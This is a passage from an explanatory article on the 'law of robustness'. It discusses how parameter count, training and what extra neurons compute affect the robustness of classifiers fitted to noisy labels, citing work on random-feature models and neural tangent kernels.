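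### Large models and simple functions

The laws of robustness allow simple robust classifiers that don't fit the noise. In the earlier example of two opposite caps on a 3,072-dimensional sphere, suppose that a tenth of 50,000 training labels are wrong. The robust classifier that divides the sphere at the equator has only 3,072 weights. It predicts every true label correctly, so it doesn't match the 5,000 wrong training labels. Fitting the wrong labels too, with a Lipschitz constant of order one, would take on the order of 154 million parameters, and the larger classifier would then be wrong around thousands of training inputs.

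A network with 154 million parameters can also compute the linear classifier. Training selects one function from those that a network of a given size can compute. Large networks may therefore help robustness even when the best function is simple, for instance by making that function easier to find. The laws don't cover this because they don't describe training.

Having nd parameters does not ensure robustness either. Peter describes results by Simone Bombari and co-workers on random-feature models, in which the hidden weights stay at their random starting values and training changes only the last layer. By their measure of sensitivity, these models remain fragile at any size. Under the neural tangent kernel approximation, however, some networks become robust once the number of parameters is about nd. Vardi and colleagues trained large networks and found them fragile at every width they tried.

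Robustness depends more on what the additional neurons compute than on how many there are. In Nakkiran's first task, 80,000 neurons that round the coordinates make the classifier robust, whereas a million that only pass the coordinates on to the sum would leave it as fragile as the linear classifier.
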